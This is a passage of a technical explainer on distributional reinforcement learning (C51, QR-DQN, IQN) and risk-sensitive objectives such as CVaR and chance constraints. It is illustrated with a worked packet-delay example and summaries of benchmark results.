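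If a result y falls between the fixed returns z_i and z_{i+1}, the projection assigns a fraction (z_{i+1} − y)/(z_{i+1} − z_i) of its probability to z_i and the rest to z_{i+1}. On a grid of 1, 4, 7 and 10 ms, for example, a delay of 6 ms becomes 4 ms with probability 1/3 and 7 ms with probability 2/3, so the average is still 6 ms. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that the projection preserves the mean if the grid covers every possible outcome. However, the projection increases the spread.

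The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p_i$$

Here m_i is the target probability of the i-th return and p_i is the network's prediction. Averaged over many samples, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average target probabilities.

It might seem more natural to train on the Wasserstein distance, since the convergence proof uses it. But minimising the distance to individual samples can give the wrong answer. Suppose a network has to learn the probability μ that a hop is slow from one packet at a time. For a fast packet, the distance between prediction and sample is 4μ ms, and for a slow packet it is 4(1 − μ) ms. With 90% of packets fast, the average is

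$$0.9 \times 4\mu + 0.1 \times 4(1-\mu) = 0.4 + 3.2\mu$$

which is lowest at μ = 0. The network would learn that slow hops never happen. Cross-entropy gives the correct answer of 0.1. C51 therefore had a sound loss but no convergence proof at first. Rowland and colleagues supplied one in 2018 for simpler forms of the algorithm, using the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities.

C51's weakness is its fixed range of returns. It records any return below the grid as the lowest value on the grid, however bad the return was. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) explains that a narrow range cuts off extreme returns, while a wide one leaves the same number of grid values too far apart. It also finds that no single range suits every policy an agent goes through during training. Its algorithm learns the ends of the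 range instead of fixing them, and performs as well as a fixed range on most simulated control tasks and better on several. However, the algorithm is designed for networks that estimate mean returns, so the range it learns may leave out rare bad returns. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), which trains large networks on many tasks at once, instead rescales each task's rewards to fit the grid.

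### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities and learned quantiles

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed this arrangement. Its algorithm, QR-DQN, represents a distribution by N returns, each with probability 1/N, and learns the values of those returns. Because the returns aren't restricted to a fixed grid, the designer doesn't have to choose a range and the algorithm doesn't need a projection step.

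The N returns estimate quantiles. The Wasserstein distance is smallest when their quantile levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With four returns, the slices are 0 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2 and so on, so the levels are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

A network can learn a quantile from individual samples with the quantile regression loss. If y is a sample and q is the current estimate of the τ-quantile, the loss is

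$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

Each sample above the estimate raises it in proportion to τ, and each sample below lowers it in proportion to 1 − τ. These changes balance when a fraction τ of the samples lies below the estimate.

If the estimate of the 7/8-quantile of the two-hop delay is 5 ms, the 81% of packets that take 2 ms push it down with a total force of 0.81 × 1/8 ≈ 0.10. The other 19% push it up with a force of 0.19 × 7/8 ≈ 0.17, so the estimate rises. At 7 ms, 99% of packets push it down with a force of about 0.12 and 1% push it up with a force of about 0.01, so it falls. From either starting point, the estimate settles at 6 ms.

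The force doesn't depend on how far away a sample is. If the slowest 1% of packets took 1,000 ms instead of 10 ms, the estimate would still settle at 6 ms. This makes learning stable when outcomes vary widely, but it also means that nothing beyond the top quantile affects any of the estimates. (QR-DQN's usual loss differs slightly: close to the estimate, the force grows with the distance, which avoids an abrupt change of direction at zero.)

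In the full algorithm, the samples come from the distributional Bellman equation. The algorithm takes each of the N returns for the best next action, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward, and compares the result with each of the N current estimates. Dabney and colleagues prove that this converges for a fixed policy under a stricter form of the Wasserstein distance, which measures only the largest gap between quantiles. The learned distribution is still an approximation, limited by N.

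They also compared a learned distribution with measured returns, which few of these papers do. In a small grid world with wind and random moves, they ran 1,000 episodes of a fixed policy to measure the distribution of returns from the starting position. They then trained a simple version of their algorithm with 32 quantiles on 10,000 episodes, and the Wasserstein distance between the learned and measured distributions fell as intended. This is good evidence that the algorithm learns the overall shape, but weaker evidence for the tail, since 1,000 episodes contain only about ten from the worst 1%.

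Networks that learn quantiles separately can estimate a 0.9-quantile below the 0.8-quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later variants that force the estimates into the right order. It also describes a 2025 method that learns quantiles together with expectiles. An expectile is a smooth analogue of a quantile that, unlike a quantile, depends on how far away the samples are.

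### The two-hop distribution in four numbers

The choice between a grid and quantiles can determine whether an approximation includes a rare failure at all. The table compares the exact two-hop distribution with three approximations, each using four stored numbers.

| Representation | Stored distribution | Mean | Probability of exceeding 8 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 ms (81%), 6 ms (18%), 10 ms (1%) | 2.80 ms | 1% |
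| Four quantiles | 2, 2, 2 and 6 ms (25% each) | 3.00 ms | 0 |
| Grid of 1, 4, 7 and 10 ms | 54%, 33%, 12% and 1% | 2.80 ms | 1% |
| Grid of 0, 2, 4 and 6 ms | 0%, 81%, 0% and 19% | 2.76 ms | 0 |

The four quantiles miss the 10 ms outcome because the highest is at level 7/8, and 99% of packets take 6 ms or less. Evenly spaced quantiles include it only if there are more than 50 of them. Bellemare's lecture lists "ignores distribution tails" as a drawback of quantiles. The grid from 1 to 10 ms keeps the outcome because it includes a point at 10 ms, but a designer who didn't know that 10 ms was possible might have chosen the grid that ends at 6 ms.

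These figures come from approximating the finished distribution once. A learning algorithm approximates at every update, and the errors can build up. On the grid from 1 to 10 ms, the relay's 5 ms delay is split between 4 and 7 ms before the source adds its own hop. The estimated probability of a 10 ms total is then about 1.8%, nearly twice the true value. Bellemare calls this diffusion error. A grid with 1 ms steps would avoid it here, because every delay would fall on a grid point.

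With four quantiles, the accumulated error is in the opposite direction. Only 10% of packets are slow at the relay, too few to affect the 7/8-quantile, so all four of the relay's quantiles are 1 ms. At the source, 90% of targets are then 2 ms, so all four quantiles settle at 2 ms. The algorithm would learn that every packet takes 2 ms, and its estimate of the mean would also be wrong.

Diffusion also makes the shape of a learned distribution hard to interpret. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that C51 often learned nearly bell-shaped distributions for Atari games, even though the games were deterministic in the version they used. They attributed the shape to repeated discounting on a fixed grid. A smooth tail in C51's output can therefore be partly a product of the algorithm.

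### IQN: any quantile on request

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed list of quantiles in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level τ as an input. Given a state and τ = 0.5, the network outputs the median return of each action, and given τ = 0.995 it outputs the 0.995-quantile. It converts τ into 64 cosine values, passes them through a small trained layer, and multiplies the result by its internal description of the state.

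To train the network, the agent draws random levels τ for the current state and τ′ for the next one. For each pair, it calculates the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a') - Z_\tau(s,a)$$

where Z_τ(s,a) is the network's estimate of the τ-quantile. It then applies the quantile regression loss for τ to this error. In tests on six Atari games, eight random levels for each state were enough to get most of the long-term benefit.

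The size of the network and the amount of training now limit the approximation, rather than the number of quantiles. In the two-hop example, IQN can represent the 10 ms outcome at any level above 0.99. But if it draws levels uniformly at random between 0 and 1, only about one in 100 is above 0.99. With eight draws per training step, about one step in 13 includes such a level. For most of the rest of its training, the network's output above 0.99 depends on how it generalises from lower levels.

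Another approach is to train a network that turns random noise into sample returns, as a GAN does. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) use such a network to learn the return together with its gradient, which is how the return changes with the action. Their proofs start from the Wasserstein distance, but they train with a different measure that compares sets of samples, because Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate and train on directly. With this measure, they can also prove convergence if the environment and policy are smooth enough.

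### The Atari results

All three algorithms became known for their scores on 57 Atari 2600 games. The comparison was with DQN, a deep Q-network from 2015. These are the best scores from training on 200 million frames, as percentages of a human baseline:

| Algorithm | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% |
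| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% |

Rainbow combines C51 with five other improvements to DQN, so IQN came close to it with a much simpler design. A rerun of QR-DQN in the IQN paper, averaged over three training runs, scored 864% and 193%, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary.

The mean scores can depend heavily on a single game. Bellemare and colleagues originally reported a mean of 1,010% of the human baseline for C51 and later corrected it to 701%. The whole difference came from Atlantis, where they had let episodes run past the standard 30 minutes. With the time limit, C51's score on that game fell from 22,824% to 5,199%. The median across games stayed at 178%.

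Progress was also uneven across games. In the QR-DQN experiments, every algorithm scored below 10% of the human score on about a tenth of the games. C51 had lower overall scores than QR-DQN, but its average shortfall was slightly smaller on the games where agents still did worse than humans.

None of these numbers measures the accuracy of a tail, because the benchmark recorded only average scores.

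### Why the distribution helps an agent that uses only the mean

The size of these agents' improvement is surprising because they used only the mean of the distribution they learned, which DQN estimates directly. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several explanations in 2017. Learning a distribution might reduce the instability caused by a changing policy, give the network a richer set of things to predict, or be an easier optimisation problem. It might also help when the agent can't observe everything relevant. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on hidden registers, and C51 learned a distribution with two peaks instead of a single value in between.

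Lyle and colleagues tested the idea by giving an ordinary learner and a distributional one the same experience. They proved that if each state and action has its own table entry, and the grid covers all possible returns, the two learners have identical means after every update. In the two-hop example, the ordinary target after a slow first hop is 5 + 1.4 = 6.4 ms. The distributional target is 6 ms with probability 0.9 and 10 ms with probability 0.1, which also averages 6.4 ms. If both learners move the same fraction of the way towards their targets, their means stay equal and they make the same choices. The distributional learner therefore cannot have less noisy means or better policies.

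A similar result holds for some linear models, but not for neural networks. Experiments on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum, fit this pattern. Linear DQN learned faster than linear C51, but C51 generally did better when both used neural networks. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in a network's earlier layers and from the way C51 produces its probabilities.

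If richer predictions explained the benefit, it should shrink when the network makes fewer of them. The IQN team expected that with only one random quantile in each training step, their agent might do little better than DQN. It still scored about three times as high as DQN on their six test games. This suggests that something else matters, though the test is not conclusive because the network still predicts many different quantiles over the course of training.

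Most of C51's advantage probably comes from its cross-entropy loss. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested HL-Gauss, which uses a grid and cross-entropy like C51 but doesn't model the return distribution. It spreads the ordinary single-number target over nearby grid values in a bell shape whose width the designer chooses. On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss scored higher than both C51 and an agent trained with the usual squared error. When the team kept the grid of probabilities but trained it with squared error, the improvement disappeared.

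A plausible reason is that the two losses respond differently to unusual targets. With squared error, a target ten times further from the estimate pulls on it ten times as hard. With cross-entropy, the pull on each of the network's raw outputs is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which is never more than 1. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018), which introduced the bell-shaped targets, highlights that the gradients do not grow large or vary widely. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) studied the same loss in ordinary prediction problems in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, and also attributed its benefits to easier optimisation rather than to the extra information in a distribution.

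Noise seems to matter too. When Farebrother and colleagues added random amounts to the rewards in a fixed dataset, HL-Gauss got worse more slowly than squared error. Their Atari games normally repeat the previous action 25% of the time to create randomness. When the researchers turned this off, squared error did about as well as HL-Gauss, and both did better than C51.

Theory also gives a reason to learn distributions. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) compares how quickly an agent's average cost approaches the best possible as it gets more data. With squared error, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If the agent fits a whole distribution by maximum likelihood and the outcomes vary little, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A hundred times as much data then reduces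 it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. This doesn't contradict Lyle and colleagues, who compared matched updates in simple models, whereas Wang and colleagues compare different losses over general families of predictors. The faster rate requires a stronger assumption, that the family of predictors contains the true distribution and not just its mean. Like the Atari scores, the result concerns average performance.

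Researchers now widely use cross-entropy to train networks that estimate returns, often with no interest in risk. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted it because squared error is sensitive to outliers. *XQCfD* (2026), which speeds up learning with earlier data and policies, uses C51's projection and loss almost unchanged. A network trained this way still estimates the return distribution, within the limits of its grid.

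An HL-Gauss network also outputs a probability for each value on a grid, but these probabilities are not a return distribution. In the two-hop example, its targets at the source would be bell shapes centred on 2.4 ms after a fast first hop and 6.4 ms after a slow one. The relay's slow hops are already averaged into its mean delay of 1.4 ms, so there is no peak at 10 ms. Any probability the network assigns to delays over 8 ms depends on the width the designer chose for the bell.

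## Choosing actions by the tail

An agent that has learned a return distribution for every action still needs a rule for comparing those distributions. Even in simple choices, rules designed to avoid rare bad outcomes can lead to different actions.

### What each objective ignores

Suppose a controller can send a command by any of three routes, and the command has a deadline of 10 ms:

- The steady route always takes 8 ms.
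- The jittery route takes 2 ms with probability 98% and 11 ms with probability 2%.
- The stalling route takes 3 ms with probability 99% and 100 ms with probability 1%.

The table gives each route's score in milliseconds under six objectives. Lower is better.

| Objective | Steady | Jittery | Stalling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 8.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | Jittery |
| 0.99-quantile | 8.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | Stalling |
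| Average of the slowest 2% (CVaR) | 8.0 | 11.0 | 51.5 | Steady |
| Mean plus variance | 8.0 | 3.8 | 97.1 | Jittery |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 95.4 | Jittery |
| Lowest mean with at most 1% late | 8.0 | not allowed | 4.0 | Stalling |

A limit on the probability of lateness ignores how late a command is, just as a quantile ignores everything beyond it. The limit rejects the jittery route, whose late commands miss the deadline by 1 ms, and accepts a route whose late commands miss it by 90 ms.

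*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the good end of the distribution, where the goal is to produce rare excellent results. Once a result passes the threshold, improving it further does not raise the objective. The paper therefore averages the log-probability of exceeding each threshold across all thresholds. A controller could similarly combine many deadlines.

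CVaR counts how late the slowest commands are but ignores all the others. If an engineer cut the delay of 98% of the steady route's commands from 8 ms to 1 ms, its score would still be 8 ms. The ranking also depends on the fraction chosen. For the slowest 5% of commands, the jittery route has the better score, at 5.6 ms.

Luo's *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (2024) examines the limitations of variance penalties and proposes the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent outcomes. Extreme outcomes affect it less than they affect variance because it doesn't square the differences. The stalling route has 59 times the variance of the jittery one but only about five times the Gini deviation. Like variance, the Gini deviation also penalises unusually good outcomes. Some algorithms penalise the variance of each step's reward as a substitute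 for the variance of the return, which can also mislead. For example, if rewards of +1 and −1 always come in pairs, the algorithm penalises their variance even though the total never changes.

Entropic risk, the measure behind exponential utility, weights long delays exponentially:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta D}\right]$$

The average inside the logarithm is the one in Chernoff's bound. When β is small, the measure is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the worst outcomes increasingly determine the score, and at β = 2 per millisecond the steady route has the better score. The measure uses every outcome, but β is hard to set because it does not correspond to a deadline or a fraction of packets. The β used in the table, 1 per millisecond, would give an infinite score to the simple queue with a mean delay of 1 ms.

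Yoo, Park and Woo, in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that can switch between risk measures, because punctuality might matter most for a self-driving delivery van, while safety should come first for a car carrying young children. The agent scores a return distribution by a weighted average of its quantiles and takes the weights as an input. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, and equal weights on only the worst 10% give CVaR. In tests on locomotion, finance and driving, the agent performed comparably to agents trained separately for each measure.

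### When the best plan changes halfway

So far the controller has made only one decision. When an agent makes several decisions in a row, it cannot minimise the CVaR of the total delay by choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step.

Suppose a packet crosses two hops. The first takes 1 ms with probability 90% and 10 ms with probability 10%. At the relay, the agent chooses between a fixed link, which always takes 4 ms, and a variable link, which takes 2 ms with probability 80% and 7 ms with probability 20%. The variable link averages 3 ms. The designer wants the lowest CVaR of the total delay, averaged over the slowest 20% of packets. There are four possible plans:

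| After a fast first hop | After a slow first hop | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 5.9 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Fixed | Variable | 5.8 ms | 9.0 ms |
| Variable | Fixed | 5.0 ms | 11.0 ms |
| Variable | Variable | 4.9 ms | 10.5 ms |

The best plan for CVaR is to use the fixed link after a fast first hop and the variable link after a slow one. A packet that has already taken 10 ms will be among the slowest 20% whichever link it uses, so only its average delay matters, and the variable link has the lower average. These packets make up half of the slowest 20%. The other half is the slowest of the packets that had a fast first hop, so after a fast first hop, avoiding a long delay on the second hop matters more than a low average.

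Now suppose the agent recalculates at the relay after a slow first hop. The slowest 20% of the remaining delays average 4 ms on the fixed link and 7 ms on the variable link, so the agent abandons its plan and switches to the fixed link. If it switches after every slow first hop, the CVaR of the total delay rises from 9.0 to 9.5 ms. CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later, even though everything has gone as the agent expected.

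Many distributional agents have this flaw because they choose each action by the CVaR of the remaining return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that the policies these methods learn do not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode. Learning the return distribution more accurately would not help, since the agent in the example has the flaw even though it has the exact probabilities.

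The mean does not have this problem, and neither does entropic risk. The exponential of a total delay is the product of the exponentials for each hop, so a slow first hop multiplies the averages for both links by the same factor. The agent prefers the variable link if β is below about 0.38 per millisecond and the fixed link if it is above, whatever happened on the first hop. (With discounting, β has to shrink by a factor of γ at each step.)

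### Adding the outcome so far to the state

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed that an agent can optimise the CVaR of a whole episode if its state includes the outcome so far. Their method uses the shortfall formula for CVaR, which for delays means finding the target b that minimises b plus the average excess over b divided by τ. It works as follows:

1. Pick a target for the total delay.
2. Add the remaining budget to the state. This is the target minus the delay so far.
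3. Train an ordinary agent to minimise the average excess over the target.
4. Compare the results for different targets and keep the best.

In the two-hop example, a target of 5 ms leaves a budget of 4 ms after a fast first hop. The fixed link uses exactly 4 ms, while the variable link exceeds the budget by 0.6 ms on average. After a slow first hop, the packet is already 5 ms over budget and will finish 9 ms over on the fixed link or an average of 8 ms over on the variable link. The agent therefore follows the best plan, taking the fixed link after a fast hop and the variable link after a slow one. Its average excess is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 ms, and its CVaR is 5 + 0.8/0.2 = 9 ms. Targets of 3 and 8 ms give 12.5 and 10.5 ms, so the agent keeps the 5 ms target. Yu and Yang's radio agents, whose state includes the time left before the deadline, use the same idea.

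This method optimises the right quantity, but the budget is a continuous number, which makes the state space much larger. The agent also receives no feedback until the episode ends, because the excess isn't final until then, so it receives none in a task that never ends. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates in such a task drive all the agent's estimates to zero if the estimates have to stay bounded, as they do in most practical algorithms.

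Their solution is to pay out the same total in instalments. If z is the margin before a step and r is the step's reward, the agent receives

$$\tilde r = \min(0,\, z+r) - \min(0,\, z)$$

The margin z is positive while the agent is within budget and negative once it has overrun, and after each step it becomes (z + r)/γ. With a budget of 5 ms, a first hop of 10 ms gives the agent an immediate penalty of 5 for the overrun, and every later millisecond adds a penalty of 1. A first hop of 1 ms brings no penalty. The total penalty is the same as before, but the agent receives it as the delay happens. Muni and colleagues prove that updates with this reward converge to the correct values from any bounded starting estimates.

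The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a grid of 4 by 5 cells with craters. The robot lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each move in a crater, and it moved in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. One algorithm was given the movement probabilities, and the other, a form of Q-learning, learned from 75,000 episodes. Both used a grid of 5,000 budget values, and a single training run covered every risk level from the worst 1% to the mean. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times. When the objective covered only a small fraction of episodes, the worst ones, both algorithms achieved a better CVaR than a policy trained for the mean. As the fraction shrank, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer, safer route. The two algorithms' results matched closely except when the fraction was between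 50% and 60%, around the point where the route changed.

This confirms that the method works on a small problem, but the experiment didn't compare it with another CVaR method. The theoretical guarantee weakens quickly in the tail. Rounding the budget to a grid can cause an error in CVaR of up to γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by τ. With the experiment's γ of 0.9 and spacing of 0.044, this limit is about 0.4 points for the mean but 40 points for the worst 1%, in a task where the return is never below −100. Actual errors may be much smaller, and in the tests the gap between upper and lower estimates vanished as the grid became finer.

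### Applying CVaR stage by stage

Another remedy is to use an objective for which step-by-step choices are correct, such as nested CVaR. This method starts at the last stage, calculates the CVaR of each action and keeps the best value. It then treats that value as a guaranteed outcome when it calculates CVaR at the previous stage, and repeats the process back to the first stage.

In the two-hop example, the fixed link scores 4 ms at the relay and the variable link scores 7 ms, so the agent always takes the fixed link. At the source, the total is therefore 14 ms with probability 10% or 5 ms with probability 90%, which gives a nested CVaR of 9.5 ms. The agent never has a reason to revise this plan, and it doesn't need to remember how long the first hop took. However, it misses the plan with a CVaR of 9.0 ms.

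The nested value is also hard to interpret because it takes the worst fraction again at each stage. Always taking the variable link has a nested CVaR of 12.5 ms, although the slowest 20% of packets average 10.5 ms. The gap can grow with the number of stages. If each of ten independent hops is slow 20% of the time, nested CVaR at 20% is the average delay when all ten are slow, which happens to about one packet in ten million. Muni and colleagues note that nested objectives often make agents overly conservative.

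Nested CVaR suits planners that work backwards through a tree of possible futures. Monte Carlo tree search builds such a tree by simulating many sequences of actions from the current state, and it normally stores the average return of each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two algorithms that store a distribution of returns instead. CATSO uses a grid of returns, much like C51, while PATSO stores the returns themselves and merges the closest ones when it reaches its storage limit. To choose an action, both algorithms draw a plausible distribution for each action, calculate its CVaR and add a bonus for rarely tried actions. The researchers prove that the error in the estimated nested CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, apart from errors caused by the grid or by merging.

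Each planner ran 50 times on five small tasks, with 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per run, and its choices were tested in 200 episodes. UCT is the standard planner based on average returns. The table shows the average return in the worst 5% or 25% of episodes, depending on the task, and the average number of catastrophes, such as falling off a cliff or going bankrupt.

| Task | CVaR: UCT | CVaR: CATSO | CVaR: PATSO | Catastrophes: UCT | Catastrophes: CATSO | Catastrophes: PATSO |
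|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road navigation | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Cliff shortcut | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The new planners usually avoided catastrophes much better than UCT did, but UCT and the two other planners in the comparison were not designed to avoid them. The results therefore show that the objective matters, but not that the new planners are better than other risk-averse ones. The researchers also tuned the CVaR fraction for each task, so the results don't show how well a single fixed level of caution would work across tasks.

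A more accurate estimate did not always lead to a safer choice. On the road task, CATSO estimated the nested CVaR more accurately than PATSO but had more catastrophes and a worse CVaR. In the betting game, PATSO's estimate was more accurate, but its outcomes were worse. One possible reason is that the planners optimised nested CVaR, while the tests measured the CVaR of whole episodes.

The treasure task shows how much average reward an agent can give up by optimizing CVaR. The safe choice pays 2 points for certain. The risky choice pays 500 points with probability 40% and loses 10 otherwise, an average gain of 194. CATSO and PATSO both took the 2 points, which is correct for an objective that counts only the worst 25% of outcomes. That choice would make sense if losing 10 points meant losing the drone, but not if the points were money and the agent could play many times.

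### Learning from the worst episodes

A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the probabilities of a policy's actions directly, without first estimating the return of each action. To optimise CVaR, the standard version runs a batch of N episodes, finds the τ-quantile q of their returns and discards every episode above it. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

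R_i is the return of episode i, and the gradient on the right is the change in θ that would make the action taken at step t more likely. The factor R_i − q is never positive, so the algorithm makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, especially in episodes whose returns fell furthest below the quantile.

This method optimises the CVaR of whole episodes, so it avoids the inconsistency of step-by-step choices. However, it may settle on a local optimum. If the state doesn't include the outcome so far, it also can't find a plan like the best one in the two-hop example. Its main drawback is that it discards most of its data. With 400 episodes, it learns from only 20 at τ = 5% and four at τ = 1%.

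The discarded episodes may include the ones the agent most needs to learn from. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 in total. A short path leads through a zone where a guard appears in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. This lowers the short path's mean return by only 6.4 points, so it still has the best mean. But in the worst 5% of trips through the zone, the guard takes about 76 points on average, and a longer path around it has a much better CVaR.

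The standard algorithm never learned the long path. At times during training, the agent took that path in up to half of its episodes, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them all. In most batches, the worst episodes were those in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target. These all had a return of −32, so R_i − q was zero for each, and the policy stopped changing.

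Greenberg and colleagues prove that an algorithm is very unlikely to escape this state by luck. If 25% of episodes share the worst return and the algorithm trains on the worst 5% of each batch of 400, the chance of escaping within a million batches is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the fraction of failures in each batch becomes more predictable. They found similar limitations in distributional algorithms trained for CVaR.

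### Ways to learn from more episodes

Their remedy combines two changes. The first, soft risk, starts training on all episodes and gradually narrows the selection to the worst 5%, so that the agent sees successful strategies early on. Alone, it taught the agent the short path, which has the best mean. They therefore also made dangerous conditions more common in training, for example by raising the probability of a guard, and reweighted the episodes to correct for the change. Oversampling danger alone did not reduce the algorithm's blindness to successful strategies, but with both changes the agent learned the long path.

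The combination also worked in two more realistic simulations. In the first, a car followed an erratic driver who occasionally braked hard, and the objective covered the worst 1% of episodes. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other agents. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse than an agent trained for the mean, even when judged by CVaR. In the second simulation, the agent chose how many servers to run for user requests that had rare peaks. An agent trained for the mean normally ran four servers and responded slowly at peaks, while the standard CVaR agent ran eight all the time. The combined method normally ran five and added more when a peak arrived. The method's main limitation is that designers must be able to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in a live network.

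Luo instead builds the policy as a mixture of a risk-neutral policy and an adjustable one, reasoning that an agent often needs to be cautious in only some states. The risk-neutral part can learn from every episode and steers the agent towards higher returns. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) object that the mixture helps most when the risk-neutral and cautious policies agree in much of the environment, which designers cannot generally assume. They also warn that soft risk can leave an agent stuck with the risk-neutral strategy it learned first.

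Their method keeps every episode but reduces any return above a cap C to C. In the maze, an episode on the long path then counts as C instead of disappearing, so the algorithm can see that it was better than wandering about for −32. The method works because

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R, C)] = C - \mathbb{E}\left[(C-R)^+\right]$$

Maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall below C. Mead and colleagues prove that if C is the τ-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, every policy that maximises the average capped return is also optimal for CVaR.

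The designer doesn't know that quantile in advance, so the algorithm estimates it by moving the cap a little towards the τ-quantile of each new batch. The cap can't fall below a minimum slightly better than the CVaR of doing nothing. Without that minimum, it could sink to the return of the worst episodes, and all episodes would again have the same capped return. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in its capped running total. This reward is the same as Muni and colleagues' redistributed reward with a fixed target and no discounting, although the two methods came from different starting points.

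One of the test environments was a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time maximises the mean but leaves the agent with nothing in 74% of games. Mead and colleagues report that Return Capping consistently outperformed their baselines in this kind of environment. But the cap may be hard to estimate in an extreme tail, because for τ = 1% the quantile of a batch of 400 episodes depends on about four of them.

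### Keeping the mean and limiting lateness

A designer can avoid many of these problems by optimising the mean under a limit on the probability of a late packet. Official reliability targets take this form, and an operator can check compliance by counting late packets. Because the violation probability is an expected value, an ordinary agent can learn it from every episode. If the state includes the time remaining, the agent has no reason to change its plan partway through an episode. The agent is also rewarded for improving ordinary outcomes, which CVaR ignores.

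A common way to enforce the limit is to put a price λ on each late packet and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[D] + \lambda\, P(D > d)$$

The algorithm raises the penalty when too many packets are late and lowers it when fewer are late than the limit allows. For the three routes at the start of this section, any penalty between 179 and 403 ms leads to the stalling route, which has the lowest mean of those that are late at most 1% of the time. The designer specifies the acceptable failure rate and doesn't have to guess the penalty in advance.

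The stalling route may be a terrible choice because its late commands take 100 ms. This extra delay adds only a little to the mean, since stalls are rare. If the designer replaced mean delay with energy use, the agent would have no reason to deliver a command that had already missed its deadline.

A designer can fix this while still optimising the mean by limiting CVaR instead of the violation probability. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 tree-search planner by Zhang, Ghosh and Lan that maximises average reward under a limit on the CVaR of total cost. If the slowest 1% of commands may average at most 10 ms, only the steady route qualifies. This limit also guarantees that at most 1% of commands take longer than 10 ms. But it is stricter than the probability limit, and the agent must again track the outcome so far and learn from rare episodes.

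If a service has one deadline and any late packet is worthless, a limit on the probability of missing the deadline is the better choice. A CVaR limit is worth the extra effort when the damage grows with the delay, as when a robot drifts further off course until the next command arrives. The CVaR limit still depends on an accurate estimate of the tail, and some agents trained for CVaR have predicted their own risks incorrectly.

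## How a generative adversarial network learns a return distribution

Every tail objective depends on the estimated return distribution, and an estimate that uses a fixed grid or a short list of quantiles can miss a rare failure. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses neither and instead trains two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from target samples. Training adjusts the generator to make its samples harder to tell apart from the targets.

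In the two-hop example, a packet takes 2 ms with probability 81%, 6 ms with probability 18% and 10 ms with probability 1%. A generator that receives noise between 0 and 1 could reproduce this distribution by outputting 2 ms for noise below 0.81, 6 ms for noise between 0.81 and 0.99, and 10 ms for anything higher. IQN works similarly, but its training ties each input to a particular quantile. A GAN's generator can assign delays to noise values in any order, as long as the proportions are right.

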